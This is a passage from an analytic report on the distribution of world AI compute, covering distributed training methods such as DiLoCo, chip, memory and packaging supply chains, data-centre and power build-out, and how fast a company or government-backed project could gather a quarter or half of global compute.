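China's compute is also divided among smaller data centers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the Horinger site has about 90,000 H100e, a third as many as Colossus 1. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

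A takeover would not change China's share of world compute, but it could change the race inside China. It would give one laboratory several times as much compute as any Chinese laboratory has now. That might be enough to catch up with a foreign competitor if the competitor's advantage came partly from better use of its chips.

### Denying compute to rivals

A government can also greatly widen its project's lead by taking compute away from a rival, but this may not bring the project much closer to the 25% threshold. Suppose an American project has 20% of world compute and a Chinese rival has 5%. If the rival loses half of its compute, the American project's lead grows from four to one to eight to one. Its share of the world total stays at 20% if other customers rent the chips the rival lost, and rises to only about 20.5% if those chips sit idle.

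A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export controls had restricted sales of these chips to China for four years, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials have dealt with public comments. It needed no new law and no agreement from the countries where the data centres are.

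*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This is a guess about the worst case, since Moonshot has an interest in how officials see the rule and may find other chips.

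How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on enforcement. A data-centre operator in Malaysia may not know who controls a customer registered in Singapore, and a Chinese company can spread its work over several providers to keep its use of each one below whatever level counts as significant. The rule also doesn't affect chips already inside China. Operators still have a strong reason to comply, because they need American permission to buy the next generation of chips, and most would rather lose a Chinese customer than lose access to Nvidia's chips.

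## Could scattered compute be put to work on one project?

A project that gathered a quarter of the world's AI compute could probably put about half of it to productive use within a month of gaining access, and about 80% within a year. Most of the chips would run experiments or copies of finished models, which dozens of sites can do independently. Far fewer could help train a single model, because all the sites would have to exchange results constantly.

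The usable fraction is the share of the compute under an actor's control that can be put to productive work on one project. The ordinary inefficiency of AI work doesn't reduce this fraction. Even a well-run training job gets only a third to a half of a chip's peak speed, and a chip running at that rate counts as fully used.

### One step of a training run

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of text as the chips repeat one short cycle up to millions of times. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own portion of the data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The groups exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same corrections to every copy. No group can begin the next cycle until the slowest has delivered its gradient.

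Suppose two sites are training a model with one trillion parameters, and each step takes five seconds of computing. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 16 trillion bits to the other in each exchange. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend computing if they sat idle during every exchange.

| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 100 steps |
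|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits a second | 53 minutes | 0.2% | 14% |
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 11% | 93% |
| 64,000 gigabits a second | 0.25 seconds | 95% | over 99% |

The capacity of the link matters much more than its length. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a thousandth of the computing time in this example. Processing more data in each step would leave more time for the exchange, but beyond a certain amount, the extra data adds little to what the model learns from that step.

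Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a far larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would need 4,800 kilometres of fibre carrying 6 million gigabits a second. Each exchange of data between sites would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with five seconds for a training step, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

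A project could therefore afford to link its sites this way, but it might not have enough time. Epoch AI expects the permits for laying fibre across several states to be complicated. A project that needed to move quickly would have to start with existing links.

### Exchanging updates less often

The last column of the table shows the other way out, which is to exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", does this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the net change in its parameters, and the sites average these changes:

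average change = (1/*M*) × Σ (parameters at the start − site's parameters after *H* steps)

Here *M* is the number of sites. A second optimizer, the procedure that turns corrections into new parameters, uses the average to update the shared model, and every site resumes training from the updated model. The sites exchange about *H* times less data than they would in lockstep training, but their copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged change is a less accurate estimate of the change lockstep training would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation.

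DiLoCo's first versions still had to wait for the slowest site. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed most of that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program gives late sites a brief grace period, then merges the changes from whichever sites have reported, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. Each site sends the model in 24 pieces, one per step, and keeps computing during the transfers.

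This helps with broken chips as well as slow links. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations at that scale, a conventional run that could drop its failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, while a run split into eight independent groups did so 88% of the time. The researchers also mixed two generations of TPU in one run. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the new method, this rose to 100%, and the resulting models scored about the same on tests.

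*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports the most practical result for a project in a hurry. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centres can get from existing internet connections. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional ways of exchanging data between sites.

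These models are tiny by frontier standards. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the largest experiment for which they report the amount of data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The method compared better with conventional training as the models grew, which gives some reason to expect it to work at the frontier, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

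### What developers have trained across several sites

Frontier developers already train models across multiple sites, but they publish few details. Lockwood's reference notes list Google's first Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. For Gemini, Google grouped its chips into pods of 4,096, gave each pod a copy of the model and synchronized the pods across several data centres.

| Model | Chips | Sites | Published efficiency |
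|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | pods of 4,096 TPUs, total unpublished | several data centres | none |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | unpublished | several clusters | none |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 3,072 GPUs | two, about 1,000 km apart | over 96% of a single site's speed |
| 12-billion-parameter test model (Google DeepMind) | unpublished | four US regions | over 20 times faster than conventional exchanges |

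The clearest measurement comes from Nvidia, which trained the same 340-billion-parameter model first in one data centre in Chicago and then with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Virginia. The chips ran at 51% of their peak speed in the first case and 49% in the second, a loss of about 4%. Nvidia sells the software and so had an incentive to report good results, but the loss is consistent with the arithmetic for a fast link.

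Companies have since built networks for much larger runs. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a company manager describing "a network of sites" supporting one job. The Atlanta site alone has about 769,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI probably uses it. Google Cloud says it can connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. Neither company has published the efficiency of a run near this size, so any estimate of the losses for a project with millions of chips is an extrapolation.

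### Three families of chips

All these runs used chips from a single maker. A project that gathered a quarter of the world's compute would have Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and each family needs its own software. The best evidence that one developer can use all three comes from Anthropic, which trains and runs its Claude models on them and assigns each job to the chips that suit it. Trainium chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

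Doing this well takes scarce skills. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company had hired engineers who could reverse engineer Nvidia's GPUs to reach the instructions that control them directly. Mistakes can also be hard to find. InfoQ (2025) reported that a hidden bug in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs made one Claude model's answers worse for almost two weeks in 2025.

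Software that runs on a chip may also waste most of the chip's capacity. In six months, Nvidia made one training program nearly ten times faster on the same 256 GPUs by improving only the software. The chips were new and the first version of the program was immature, so an established program would gain much less. But a developer that moved to an unfamiliar chip in an emergency would also start with immature software.

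Some chips are poorly suited to training, however good the software. StorageReview compares the two designs of Google's newest TPUs. Google built the 8t to train models across hundreds of thousands of chips and the 8i to answer users quickly, and the two differ in their memory and in the connections between chips. Millions of 8i chips would let a project run many more copies of its models but would add little to a pretraining run.

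### Was Colossus 1 unfit for training?

Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has become the standard example of compute that its owner could not combine. In *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, Ludlow (2026) reported for Bloomberg that SpaceX had planned to train its best models on three campuses at once, but ran into delays when it connected Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment and the site's mixture of old and new chips made the delays worse. Ludlow's sources were unnamed, and SpaceX did not respond to questions. Constantin made the stronger claim that SpaceX could not make the site work for its own models, but cited only Bloomberg.

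In a second version of the story, the mixed chips alone were to blame. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a report by the South Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities that xAI used just 11% of its chips' theoretical power because the fast ones kept waiting for the slow ones. But The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* applies the 11% figure to xAI's whole fleet of about 500,000 GPUs, citing one person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company said most competitors struggled to pass 40%.

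A rough calculation also counts against this version. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 200,000 older GPUs and 30,000 newer ones, with each newer GPU worth about 2.5 H100e. If every newer chip slowed to the pace of an older one, the site would deliver 230,000 H100e instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%. Engineers could avoid most of that loss by giving the faster chips more data.

xAI had trained frontier models at Colossus 1. In February 2025 it reported running jobs there on more than 150,000 GPUs, and it later used the site for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1 is weak evidence that the site was unsuited to such training, because the same agreement gives Anthropic capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to a prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

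There is fairly good evidence that SpaceX had trouble joining Colossus 1 to its newer sites, but only weak evidence that the site was bad for training by itself. The trouble more likely came from links with too little capacity, which a project could replace in months. Distance was probably not the main obstacle, since a signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Anthropic could easily use the site because it needed more compute for inference, in which each small group of chips answers its own users without waiting for the rest.

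### Work that can be spread out

The table sorts the main kinds of AI work by how well they tolerate scattered compute, starting with the least tolerant.

| Work | Chips that must keep in step | What the sites exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A single pretraining run | all of them | corrections to every parameter, again and again |
| Reinforcement learning | only those that update the model | new versions of the model one way, finished attempts the other |
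| Experiments | those in the same experiment, often hundreds or thousands | code and results |
| Synthetic data | the few that run one copy of the model | the model once, then text |
| AI research agents | the few that run one copy of the model | code, messages and results |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the chips can be used to produce attempts, and those chips can be anywhere. A site with a link of 5 gigabits a second could receive a new version of a trillion-parameter model about once an hour. Attempts by a slightly outdated model are only somewhat less useful.

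Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is compact enough to send over an ordinary connection. Research agents need even less bandwidth, since each copy can work on its own problem and share its findings in writing, as human researchers in different cities do.

Developers have been moving toward these kinds of work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says training has changed from a single job into a range of workloads, which the company can assign to different sites. Epoch AI expects that much of a 10-gigawatt cluster would generate synthetic data and attempts for reinforcement learning.

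This shift greatly raises the usable fraction. Suppose a project controls 9.5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's compute. The largest site, Colossus 2, has roughly 1.2 million. If the project only wanted to pretrain one model and could not link its sites, its usable fraction would be 13%. If it pretrained at Colossus 2 and used the other sites for experiments and agents, it could put almost every chip to use. This estimate does not measure how much extra progress the experiments would bring.

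Spreading work out has limits too. Each site that runs the model needs a copy of it, so a project might leave out sites it could not guard against theft. Older chips may have too little memory to run the largest models well. Epoch AI warns that the trend could also reverse if a new training method required constant communication. Very small pools of compute are hardly worth collecting. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year, but it thinks their organizers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

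### The usable fraction after a month, six months and a year

The usable fraction for mixed work depends mainly on what share of the chips the project's software supports and what share of those its staff can keep productively busy. The fourth column below is the product of the two shares. Times are measured from when the project's engineers can run software on the chips, so they exclude the weeks or months it takes to get the chips from their owners. The ranges are judgements, and only some of their endpoints are based on data.

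| Time since access | Chips the software supports | Share of those in productive use | Usable fraction, mixed work | Usable fraction, one pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 65–90% | 50–75% | 33–68% | 5–13% |
| Six months | 85–95% | 70–85% | 60–81% | 15–40% |
| One year | 90–95% | 80–95% | 72–90% | 30–60% |

Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a project whose software ran only on Nvidia chips could initially use about 65% of the compute in a typical mix of chips. A project with Anthropic's engineers could also use TPUs and Trainium from the first day, which might raise that share to 90%.

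A month is enough to get a good site working. At Colossus 1, xAI began training 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, according to Lockwood. But xAI had new, uniform hardware and Nvidia's help. A project with dozens of unfamiliar sites would need trial runs at each to find faulty chips and cables, and its best engineers could not work at every site at once. They would probably start with the largest sites and with inference, which needs the least tuning. If the owners' staff resisted, even the low end of the first row could be too optimistic.

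Within six months, engineers should have adapted the main programs to the other chip families and fixed the worst inefficiencies. Coding agents could speed this up. After a year, what remained unused would mostly be old chips, isolated sites and machines under repair.

The estimates for a single pretraining run are much less certain. The 13% in the first month is the largest site's share. The later figures assume that the project first links a few of its biggest sites and then either lays more fibre or finds that DiLoCo works for frontier models. If both the extra fibre and DiLoCo failed, the fraction might stay below 20%.

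Only compute that an actor can use counts toward its share of the world total, so these losses raise the amount it must control. At the midpoint of each range for mixed work, a project would need to control about half of the world's compute to pass the 25% threshold after one month, and 31% after a year. A company that redirected its own chips would need a smaller share at first, because its engineers already know the machines and have software running on them.

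## How fast could new chips, buildings and power be added?

Anyone who ordered extra AI chips today would probably wait six months to a little over a year before the chips were running. The factories are full, so for most of that time a project could get large numbers of new chips only by taking over other buyers' orders. An emergency effort might raise the world's output of AI compute by 10 to 20% within a year. New factories and power stations would make little difference for at least two years.

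### From wafer to working chip

AI chips are made on silicon wafers 12 inches across. TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, such as 5-nanometre (5nm) and 3-nanometre (3nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area. By a common estimate, a leading-edge wafer spends three to five months in the factory.

Technicians then test the wafer and cut it into dozens of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. Advanced packaging mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. HBM supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Making it takes about six months, so they often have to begin before TSMC starts the matching wafers.

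Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the time from finished wafer to sale at about 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. Packaging, final assembly and testing take up most of that time.

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Making the wafer | 3 to 5 months |
| Cutting, packaging and testing | 8 to 14 weeks |
| Server assembly, shipping and installation | 1 to 6 months |
| Total | about 6 to 14 months |

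A chip factory can rush a few urgent wafers by moving them to the front of the line at every machine, but this stops working once every wafer is urgent. Officials had the same problem with the A-1 priority rating in 1941, when so many orders had the rating that it no longer sped them up.

### Jumping the queue

A buyer can avoid most of the wait by taking chips that somebody else ordered. Finished chips could arrive within days, and those still being packaged within about two months. This doesn't increase world output, but it raises the share that goes to the project.

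Chipmakers keep few finished chips in stock. The biggest known stockpile was about 700,000 Nvidia H200s at the end of 2025, which Nvidia probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile equalled about 4% of the AI compute then running.

If chipmakers have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of December 2026 and 39 million are running, buyers still have about 11 million to install in data centres. A project that took those chips would find it simplest to take the buildings and power the buyers had arranged for them too. It would then add nothing to the total demand for sites or electricity.

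Taking chips that are still in the factory is harder, because nobody can turn a half-finished Google TPU into an Nvidia GPU. A project that wanted a different mix would have to wait for new wafers. Once the wafers exist, shipments can rise quickly. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest came from a shift to more powerful ones. Given the lead times above, TSMC must have started most of those wafers by the spring.

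An American priority order could bind Nvidia and Broadcom, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC would have strong commercial reasons to cooperate, since most of its biggest customers are American, but it would also have to answer to Taiwan's government and to the customers who lost their places in the queue.

### Taking capacity from phones

TSMC's 3nm lines make chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI, so governments or rich buyers could push the other products out. This is already happening. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to 3nm at about the same time, and TSMC had not built enough capacity for them.

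By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3nm process but could not fill its orders, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Chiam and colleagues expected the 3nm production lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of the year, with TSMC sending some manufacturing steps to its other factories.

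They also calculate how much AI compute could be made from wafers meant for phones. Phone makers were due to get about 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would yield roughly 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, or 3.5 million H100e, which is about 12% of all the AI compute sold that year. All 437,000 wafers would yield about 14 million H100e. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would probably give somewhat more computing power per wafer.

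These chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is even scarcer than 3nm wafers. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. If memory makers used those wafers for HBM, they would get only a third or a quarter as much memory, enough to raise HBM supply by about 20 to 27%. They would also need more equipment to stack the memory chips.

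Memory makers no longer have a price incentive to shift production to HBM. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it can be more profitable than HBM under existing contracts, so AI companies would have to pay more to get more HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines for those lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

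Packaging used to be the tightest constraint. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded quickly, and Amkor, Intel and other companies can now do some of the packaging.

If phone and computer makers gave up a quarter of their leading-edge wafers and memory, AI chip output might rise by 10 to 20%, but none of the extra chips would be ready in the first six months.

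### Building new factories

A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. TSMC cannot add capacity sooner by ordering more machines, because it has run out of space in its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to take at least two years to catch up with demand. Its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, which means many of the factories from the current wave of investment will open in 2027 or later.

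A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay well. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for TSMC's previous three years of capital spending. An AI company or a government could therefore afford to finance new factories and bear the risk that demand collapses. Factories financed this way in 2023 would help greatly now, but a factory started today would contribute little before 2029.

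### Why AI compute outgrew an earlier estimate

In 2023, Davidson guessed in the *Takeoff speeds report* that chip production could grow at an instantaneous rate of about 22% a year under maximum effort. Davidson would have been surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

The estimate is an average of three rough guides:

- TSMC's revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021, which suggested a range of 15 to 30%. Its workforce grew by only 8% a year, so Davidson doubted that the faster rate could last.
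- Wartime munitions output suggested 20 to 30%.
- If the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, growth is ln 2 divided by that time, or 14% for five years and 35% for two. Davidson thought this assumption too generous and used 10 to 25%.

The midpoints are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, and their average is about 22%.

AI compute then grew much faster, and the installed stock tripled in 2025. The estimate covered spending on chips of every kind, so this growth does not refute it. Davidson treated chip improvements separately, assuming that computing power per dollar would at first keep doubling about every three years. Together the two rates imply growth of a little under 60% a year. But Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much new AI compute was added in 2025 as in 2024.

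Packaging explains most of the difference. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between those dates, it averaged about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025, a 2.1-fold increase. AI chips used most of this capacity in both years. The remaining growth, a factor of about 1.3, would come from getting more computing power out of each packaged wafer.

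Leading-edge wafer production also grew faster than Davidson expected. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.2 million 3nm and 5nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, an increase of 54%. That is an instantaneous growth rate of 43%, just above the level Davidson would have found surprising, even though there was no emergency. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch derives the wafer counts from revenue and assumed prices, and older processes, which Davidson included, probably grew more slowly. Still, Davidson's 22% now looks low for the leading-edge chips used for AI.

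AI's share of chip output has less room to rise than it did. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four American designers' AI chips used only about 12% of the world's leading-edge wafers, but over 90% of its HBM and advanced packaging. Logic wafers seemed plentiful because there was too little memory to use more of them. Little room is left on the 3nm lines that the newest chips need. If AI already has 86% of those wafers in 2027, taking the other 14% would raise its supply by only about a sixth.

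Growth in packaging capacity is slowing too. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and analysts expect it to grow only about 1.4-fold in 2026. From 2027, further growth in AI compute will depend mainly on new factories and better chips. An emergency programme could speed up both, but not within months.

### How long a data centre takes

Colossus 1 was built faster than any other large data centre on record. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that construction took 122 days, about four months, and that the company had been told to expect 24 months. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* explains that xAI started with a closed Electrolux factory, so it already had walls and a roof. xAI also says it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 H100e to September 2024 and its first 200,000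 to February 2025, more than five months later, so the 92 days probably leave out some preparation or testing.

xAI was nearly as quick the second time. It bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by late August, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to do the same. Cooling is only part of the job, however, and chips usually start running some time after the building is ready.

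Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, with Colossus 2 the fastest. It also forecast when in 2026 five sites would each reach a gigawatt. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates for late November. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, which add about 30% on average across the sites Epoch tracks.

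| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Power for computing, November 2026 | Approximate total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.6 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.9 GW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.1 GW |

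Microsoft's and Meta's sites still seem to be below one gigawatt, at least six months after they were forecast to reach it. These are some of the best-funded construction projects in the world, so a government would be unwise to plan on matching xAI's schedule at dozens of sites.

Many announced projects are delayed further or never start. Companies originally planned to open nearly 600 projects in 2026, with over 30 gigawatts of capacity. SynMax, which sells construction data, forecast in *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* that only about 200 of them would open, with about 10 gigawatts.

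An actor in a hurry would do best with buildings that already have a roof. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Prefabricated modules could be faster still. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a British research supercomputer that went from contract to working system in under four months, and reports that a modular data centre could be ready in two or three. That system was tiny by frontier standards, and nobody has yet built a gigawatt of capacity this way.

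A shortage of workers would limit a building programme less if it were spread across the country than if it were concentrated in one place. The Abilene site employed over 5,000 people to build 1.2 gigawatts, so ten gigawatts would take about 42,000 workers at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, but few of them live near any one site.

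### Where the electricity would come from

Connecting a large new power station to the American grid takes over five years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, so developers increasingly generate their own electricity on site. They usually choose gas turbines, which they can install much faster than a nuclear reactor. Generating equipment accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost, compared with 60 to 70% for chips, so a developer with billions of dollars of idle chips would gladly pay double for turbines that arrived sooner.

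Turbine makers cannot increase production quickly, and they have good reason to be careful. In the early 2000s they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the losses nearly bankrupted some of them. The three largest expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines over five years, or 20 gigawatts a year. Even if utilities bought none of these turbines, 20 gigawatts would power about 15 million H100e after overheads, roughly half of what chipmakers sold in 2026.

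Renting gas turbines is faster, but the supply is small. After Memphis residents objected to more turbines, xAI bought a disused power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. The rental company Solaris supplied many of them, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about two-thirds of its 600-megawatt fleet was serving xAI by September 2025. A second company would have found little left to rent from Solaris.

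The grid may be the largest quick source of power. Most transmission lines have spare capacity except during a few hours of peak demand. A Duke University study, which Dwarkesh Podcast cites, found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That is enough power to run more AI chips than the world is running now. During those hours, data centres could use batteries or diesel generators, or pause training. But the spare capacity is scattered across the country, and each site would need a substation and transformers. By common estimates, a large transformer takes two years or more to arrive.

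An owner can also replace old chips in a building that already has power. Newer chips do several times as much work per watt, so the site gains computing capacity without a new grid connection, although the new racks often need better cooling.

### What governments and voters have done about power

On 20 April 2026 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to support energy projects. Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists five determinations, which cover coal power, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum and natural gas. They rely on Section 303 of the Act, which lets the government buy products, promise to buy them and help finance factories.

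This power is much less coercive than the priority and allocation orders in Title I. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out that the determinations do not require companies to do anything. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), which covers large-scale infrastructure, authorises the energy secretary to spend money and waives the Act's usual preconditions, but does not mention data centres. Transport Topics' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act for Energy Projects* says the aims included lowering energy prices during the war with Iran as well as meeting demand from AI.

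Federal officials cited shortages of grid equipment and long waits for it, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. Money could ease both if it persuades manufacturers to expand, but new factories would take years to affect supply. Analysts who spoke to S&P Global (2026) thought the effects of using the Act were uncertain and that its use could be challenged in court.

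Local politics, however, has moved against new data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Lordstown, Ohio, had already banned future data centres, and a site in Michigan that OpenAI plans to use has met local opposition, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes.

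These votes will do little to stop a project in its first year, which would use sites that already exist or are nearly finished. They matter more over three years. A developer can usually find another town, as xAI found another state, but each move delays the project by months. In a declared emergency, the federal government might build on its own land or try to override local bans, but it would face lawsuits from residents who had voted against construction nearby.

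### Which input runs short first

The scarcest input depends on how much time the project has.

| Time available | What the project can still change | What it runs short of |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | who gets finished and nearly finished chips | chips, and sites with power already connected |
| One year | how much memory and 3nm capacity goes to AI | HBM, then 3nm wafers |
| Three years | how many factories and power stations open | clean rooms and memory lines; in the United States, also power equipment and permits |

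Within three months, the project could get only chips that are already in a factory, a warehouse or a data centre. Buildings would be a problem only if the project insisted on using its own. Within a year, the most likely limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because AI already uses nearly all of it, whereas some of the 3nm wafers now used for phone chips could be switched to AI chips.

The three-year answer is the least certain. Factories now under construction will have opened by then, and if they relieve the chip shortage, power will probably become the tighter limit in the United States. China would still be limited by its inability to make enough advanced chips and HBM, even though it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and makes most of the world's solar panels and transformers.

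### If a war stopped production in Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could halt most of the world's production of AI chips within days. TSMC has about 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity. It makes its 3nm chips mainly at Fab 18, in southern Taiwan, and does most of its advanced packaging on the island too. Its factory in Arizona is much smaller and uses an older process.

The world's AI compute would keep growing for a few months while owners installed the chips they had already received. On the estimates above, it would rise from about 39 million H100e at the start of 2027 to at most 50 million and then nearly stop growing. A quarter of world compute would stay at about 12.5 million H100e instead of doubling to 25 million during the year. Any actor that already had a large share would keep it. A project that had counted on getting new chips would find almost none, and could grow only by redirecting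 or seizing compute that was already running.

How long the factories stayed shut would depend on the damage. After a blockade, they might restart within months once fuel and materials arrived. If fighting destroyed the factories or their engineers fled, replacing the lost production would take at least the two to five years that a new factory normally needs, and probably longer without TSMC's staff.

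Samsung and Intel have most of the other 10% of leading-edge capacity. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025, so if Samsung and Intel made only AI chips, they could in principle start almost as many AI wafers as TSMC did that year. But designers usually need a year or more to adapt a chip to another company's process, and more of the early chips would be faulty. Tesla has a head start because it is preparing its next AI chips for both Samsung and TSMC. Packaging would be easier to replace, since Amkor has already packaged some of Nvidia's H200s and Intel's alternative method works for some TPU and Trainium chips. Most of the memory makers' factories are in South Korea, and a wider war could cut off their shipments too.

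The United States would start with about seven times as much AI compute as China, by Epoch AI's count. China would keep making some of its own chips, so the gap would slowly narrow. But even if China doubled its stock while the United States added nothing, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

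## How long would it take to reach a quarter or half of world compute?

A company acting alone would probably need about two years to get a quarter of the world's AI compute. It might get there in eight to twelve months if it took a third of all new chips, but it is unlikely ever to reach half. A project backed by American emergency powers could reach a quarter in two to twelve months and half in nine months to two years. These estimates depend mainly on how much running compute the actor redirects and what share of new compute it captures.

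### A formula for the share

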